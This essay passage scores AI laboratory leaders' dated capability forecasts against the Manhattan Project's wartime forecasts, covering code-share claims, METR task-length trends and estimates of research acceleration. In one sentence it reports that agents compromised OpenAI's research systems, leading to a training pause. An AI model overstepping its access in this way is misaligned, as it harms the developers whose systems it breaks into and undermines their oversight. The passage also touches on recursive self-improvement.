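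Nobody could have made this calculation in 1942, because the first nuclear power stations were more than ten years away. A planner would have had to use chemical works and ordinary power stations as the reference class, and guess how much to add for processes that nobody had run on a large scale.

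## Dated predictions by leaders of AI laboratories, compared with the wartime record

Since 2024 the heads of several companies that build advanced AI have predicted when they would reach their own goals, much as Compton, Bush and Groves did. Only a few of the dates have passed. Elon Musk's date was too early, Dario Amodei's prediction about computer code came true at his own company some months late, and OpenAI met the first of its two targets. Nearly all the wartime forecasts were too early, but some forecasts about AI have been too cautious.

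### Ten predictions and their wording

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set the most precise targets. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* describes the second as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own. Altman called both dates "plausible", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* also quotes his warning that "We may totally fail at this goal".

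On 6 March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that what it calls powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic 2025). The summary on its website was firmer: "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission also stated without qualification that the technology would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. A reader could therefore infer an earliest date, an expected date or a near-certain deadline. The December 1942 report to Roosevelt had the same fault, with a summary more hopeful than the body.

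Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made three more predictions the following week, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He also predicted that in two, three or maybe four years there would be models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, able to do anything a person can do on a computer. He was 70 or 80 per cent confident in this last prediction, one of the few given with a stated probability. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most software engineering.

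Two other leaders predicted when artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, would arrive. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, expected AI smarter than the smartest human probably in 2025, or within two years. CNBC reported in March 2025 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI to start emerging over the next five to ten years.

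| Made | Forecaster | Event | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Missed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Late at Anthropic; missed across the industry |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Disputed |
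| March 2025 | Amodei | Nobel-level models in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| March 2025 | Hassabis | AGI starts to emerge | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| October 2025 | Altman | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Met |
| October 2025 | Altman | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI handles most software engineering | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |
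| June 2026 | Anthropic | Tasks that take a skilled person days | End of 2026 | Met |

Musk's prediction is the easiest to score, since both of his dates had passed by June 2026. That month, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own research, that Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing goals in engineering and research.

### The share of code that AI writes

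Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced, and on that reading the prediction failed. *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* cites figures of about 25 per cent at Google in late 2024 and 30 per cent at Microsoft in mid-2025. The Google figure predates the prediction, so it cannot be used to test it. The Microsoft figure falls within the prediction's window and is a third of what Amodei forecast.

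A more generous reading limits the prediction to Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he narrowed the claim to many teams. The same month, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the prediction even for Anthropic. It put the AI share of code merged into the company's shared codebase at about 50 per cent, with only a minority of teams near 90. Including single-use scripts would have brought the share closer to Amodei's figure.

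Redwood Research interpreted the forecast as roughly a 65 per cent chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better. The scientists whom Cherwell quoted in 1941 scored about twice that, while always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

The dispute then shifted from whether to when. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, put the AI share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic published a lower measurement in June, reporting that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that its leaders' higher estimates included scripts and experimental code. It called the 80 per cent figure conservative, because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

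If Cherny was right, AI passed 90 per cent within ten and a half months of Amodei's forecast. That makes the duration ratio at most about 1.8 measured against the latest date in his range and 2.4 against the midpoint. If the test is merged code, and AI's share of it passed 90 per cent only in May 2026, the ratios are 2.3 and 3.1. Either way, Amodei did worse proportionally than most of the wartime forecasters. But he was only four to eight months late, and he foresaw a very large change, since Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025.

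Redwood Research made the better forecast. In October it estimated that the threshold would be reached nine to fifteen months after Amodei's prediction, between December 2025 and June 2026. It had the advantages of seven more months of evidence and no product to sell.

The twelve-month prediction is harder to score because Amodei qualified it with "may". According to Cherny, it came true at Anthropic two months early, but by the company's measurement it had not quite come true two months after it was due.

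### The research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had allowed 337 days, counting to the end of September, and the announcement came after 313, a duration ratio of 0.93.

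OpenAI's data support the claim fairly well on that definition. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) for every workday of human labour. The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need supervision too, so this does not disqualify the system as an intern. A stricter critic could object that the October announcement described only an intern-level assistant, and that the full definition appeared in the same post as the claim to have met it.

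The result resembles Compton's timetable of January 1942, which also set two dates. Compton's project reached the first milestone, the chain reaction, in 92% of the time he had allowed, but the second stage took a third longer than planned. OpenAI's second stage also adds a new requirement, that the automated researcher deliver whole projects. Yet high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026.

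### Powerful AI

Anthropic's predicted date for powerful AI is now weeks or months away. The company defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every digital interface available to a person at a computer, can work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and can control laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections.

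Progress on the third part is the easiest to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model can complete half the time. *When AI builds itself* puts this at about four minutes for the best Claude model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. A later model, Mythos Preview, managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Anthropic expected models to be able to complete days-long tasks in 2026, but weeks-long tasks only in 2027. By that extrapolation, the most demanding piece of this part will arrive in the second half of the predicted window or after it.

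The first part depends on judgement, and the evidence on it is older and more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and had models suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Those results date from the spring, and the models have improved quickly since.

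Redwood Research worried in 2025 that if Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI proved wrong, the company would not admit it, or would admit it only after the date had passed instead of revising the forecast during 2026. It is too early to tell whether that worry was justified. Vannevar Bush revised his dates for the atomic bomb, but only in private.

### What other forecasters expect

In October 2025, Redwood Research's median date for fully automating research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032, although it thought this could plausibly happen before 2029. Amodei had expected AI to do any remote work by March 2029 at the latest, nearly three years before that median.

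The real gap is probably wider, because research engineering is only one kind of remote work. But outsiders are not always right, as experiments by Buehler and his colleagues showed. Redwood Research also made this forecast before the rapid progress of 2026.

Anthropic's staff did not fully agree even on how good Claude's code already was. According to Anthropic, many of them thought in mid-2026 that it was about as good as human code, and that it had been worse in late 2025. The company expected it to be better than human code within the year.

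METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the current rate of progress instead of predicting a date. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

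Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company can therefore check only part of the reasoning.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

By March 2025, the length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown from Claude's hour and a half to 12 hours after three more doublings, or 21 months, in December 2026. Models reached 12 hours after 12 months, a duration ratio of 0.57, as the doubling time dropped to about four months.

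Official estimates of how much AI speeds up research also became outdated within months. A document that Anthropic published with its Mythos model earlier in 2026 put the overall speed-up "well short of" twofold, as METR (2026) noted in July. By November METR estimated that the rate of improvement had doubled. The first figure concerns the research effort and the second its results, so they do not measure quite the same thing, but little in Anthropic's wording suggested that a doubling was near.

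Some outside forecasts also predicted progress later than it came. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, described AI gradually taking over AI research, and many readers thought its timeline extreme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged METR's result to be several months ahead of that timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor.) His judgement relies on the twofold estimate. With the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, the lead would be smaller or might disappear.

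None of the main wartime forecasts erred in this direction. Adding a third to the predicted wait in every AI laboratory's forecast would have made Amodei's forecast about code more accurate but the research intern forecast less accurate.

### A missing end point

AGI has no physical test comparable to the bomb's. Leaving aside steady production, the bomb met the different definitions of "ready" within about a month in the summer of 1945, and nobody could dispute that a city had been destroyed on 6 August. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman calls the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and describes AGI as a process lasting several years.

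The choice of definition can move a date by months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working week takes more than nine months. Two people who watched the same progress could disagree by that much about when "long tasks" arrived. This is a reason to trust a laboratory's dates, and especially its announcements of success, less than Groves's date for the gun-type bomb.

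Altman responded by setting a goal for an automated researcher instead of trying to satisfy everyone about AGI. This helps, because people can at least argue about whether a system delivers research projects. It would help more if OpenAI published the test for March 2028 well before that date. Redwood Research has similarly asked Anthropic for predictions 3 to 12 months ahead with clear criteria, and has promised to praise chief executives who make them. But defining a test is becoming harder even for specialists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are outgrowing METR's measurements.

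### How much of the science is settled

When the Military Policy Committee made its graded forecast in December 1942, Fermi's pile had just run and physicists were at least 95 per cent sure that uranium-235 would explode. The remaining work was mostly engineering. The AI companies, by contrast, do not know whether their present methods can reach their goals. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce good judgement about which problems to work on. If they cannot, progress may have to wait for a new idea that nobody can schedule, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models. Amodei put his own chance of being wrong at 20 or 30 per cent, which included the possibility that the technology would stop improving.

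On this point, forecasts of AGI resemble those of 1941 more than those of late 1942, and deserve less trust than the latter.

Wartime forecasts were inaccurate even when the physics was settled. The MAUD Committee had a good estimate of the bomb's critical mass, but its forecast was still off by 19 months because of delays with pumps, barriers and magnets. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through sudden insights, that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this work well.

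AI developers also get much more feedback. A partly built bomb does not explode, so Groves had no smaller explosions against which to check his forecast. An AI company tests a new model every few months and can see whether it is on the trend. That makes forecasts for the next year more trustworthy than the wartime ones. It helps less with distant goals, because a trend can hold for years and then flatten. The wartime project had a similar reversal when Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944, after it had passed its firing tests that spring.

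### Public forecasts and secret ones

Bush's forecasts went to a President who could cancel the project, while AI laboratory leaders speak to investors, employees, customers and regulators. OpenAI set its research targets while completing a legal restructuring that made it easier to raise money. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood Research points out that Amodei gains if people believe both that his predictions came true and that AI is advancing fast. These incentives are a reason to trust short dates less.

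Bush and the programme chiefs had the same motive in wartime, despite the secrecy, because they were also asking for approval and priority. Outsiders can at least check public predictions. Redwood Research checked Amodei's about seven months after he made it, whereas Roosevelt returned his copies of the wartime forecasts to the man who had written them.

Public statements can also understate progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version that gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The gap is small, but a company may have reason to avoid the larger number when fast progress would trigger extra duties under its safety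 policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't correct for the audience by always moving the date in the same direction, because a figure in an interview about future products is probably too optimistic, while one in a safety report may be too low.

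### Money, computers and people

Groves had the bomb ready within seven months of the date forecast in the December 1942 summary, partly by spending 5½ times the estimate. AI companies can also try to meet their dates by spending more. Altman planned to run the automated researchers on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic forecast that training a single leading model would require about five gigawatts of power by 2027, roughly the output of five large power stations, and urged the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new supply for the industry. This willingness to spend is a reason to trust the companies' dates more than those of a company with a fixed budget.

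Computers are also easier to redirect than wartime factories. When Groves changed the barrier for K-25, workers had to strip and re-equip a whole plant. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power used for that class of model fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power was shifted to other models within the same week.

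Some shortages affect everyone, however, as skilled labour did in 1943. Anthropic names chip production and the electricity grid as possible limits. People are another. Its engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and reviewing it all has become a bottleneck. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster, and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If coding were half the work of research and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its speed.

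AI can increase the amount of code written by more than it increases useful work. METR suggested that AI might write some low-stakes code more than 20 times as fast, but that this code might be only 5 to 20 per cent as valuable as the rest. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

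### Research that speeds itself up

Unlike the wartime uranium plants, AI models help to build better versions of themselves, so a forecaster who assumes the past pace of progress may give a date that is too late. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

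As a rough calculation, suppose a goal requires 1.29 times as much work as its forecasters believed, the median overrun for the bomb. At the pace they assumed, it will take 29 per cent longer than forecast. At 1.4 times that pace, it will take 92 per cent of the forecast time, and at double the pace, 65 per cent. But the leaders may already have counted on AI's help when they chose their dates, in which case the speed-up gives them no extra margin.

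The companies can also decide to slow down, which nobody running the bomb project intended to do. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems. Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The forecasts therefore depend on the companies not slowing down, much as the wartime forecasts depended on the project's priority, and this is a reason to expect somewhat later dates. So far there has been little delay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside Amodei's own appeals for a slowdown.

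The wartime ratios imply modest delays for the targets that are still open. If powerful AI is due around New Year 2027, the median ratio of 1.29 would move it to July 2027. Compton's timetable is a closer match for OpenAI's automated researcher, because the first milestone has already arrived on time. If the second stage overran by a third, as Compton's did, the researcher would be ready in October 2028 instead of March. If OpenAI chose March 2028 without allowing for faster research, research at 1.4 times the pace would bring the date back to early March 2028, and research at twice the pace would bring it forward to September 2027.
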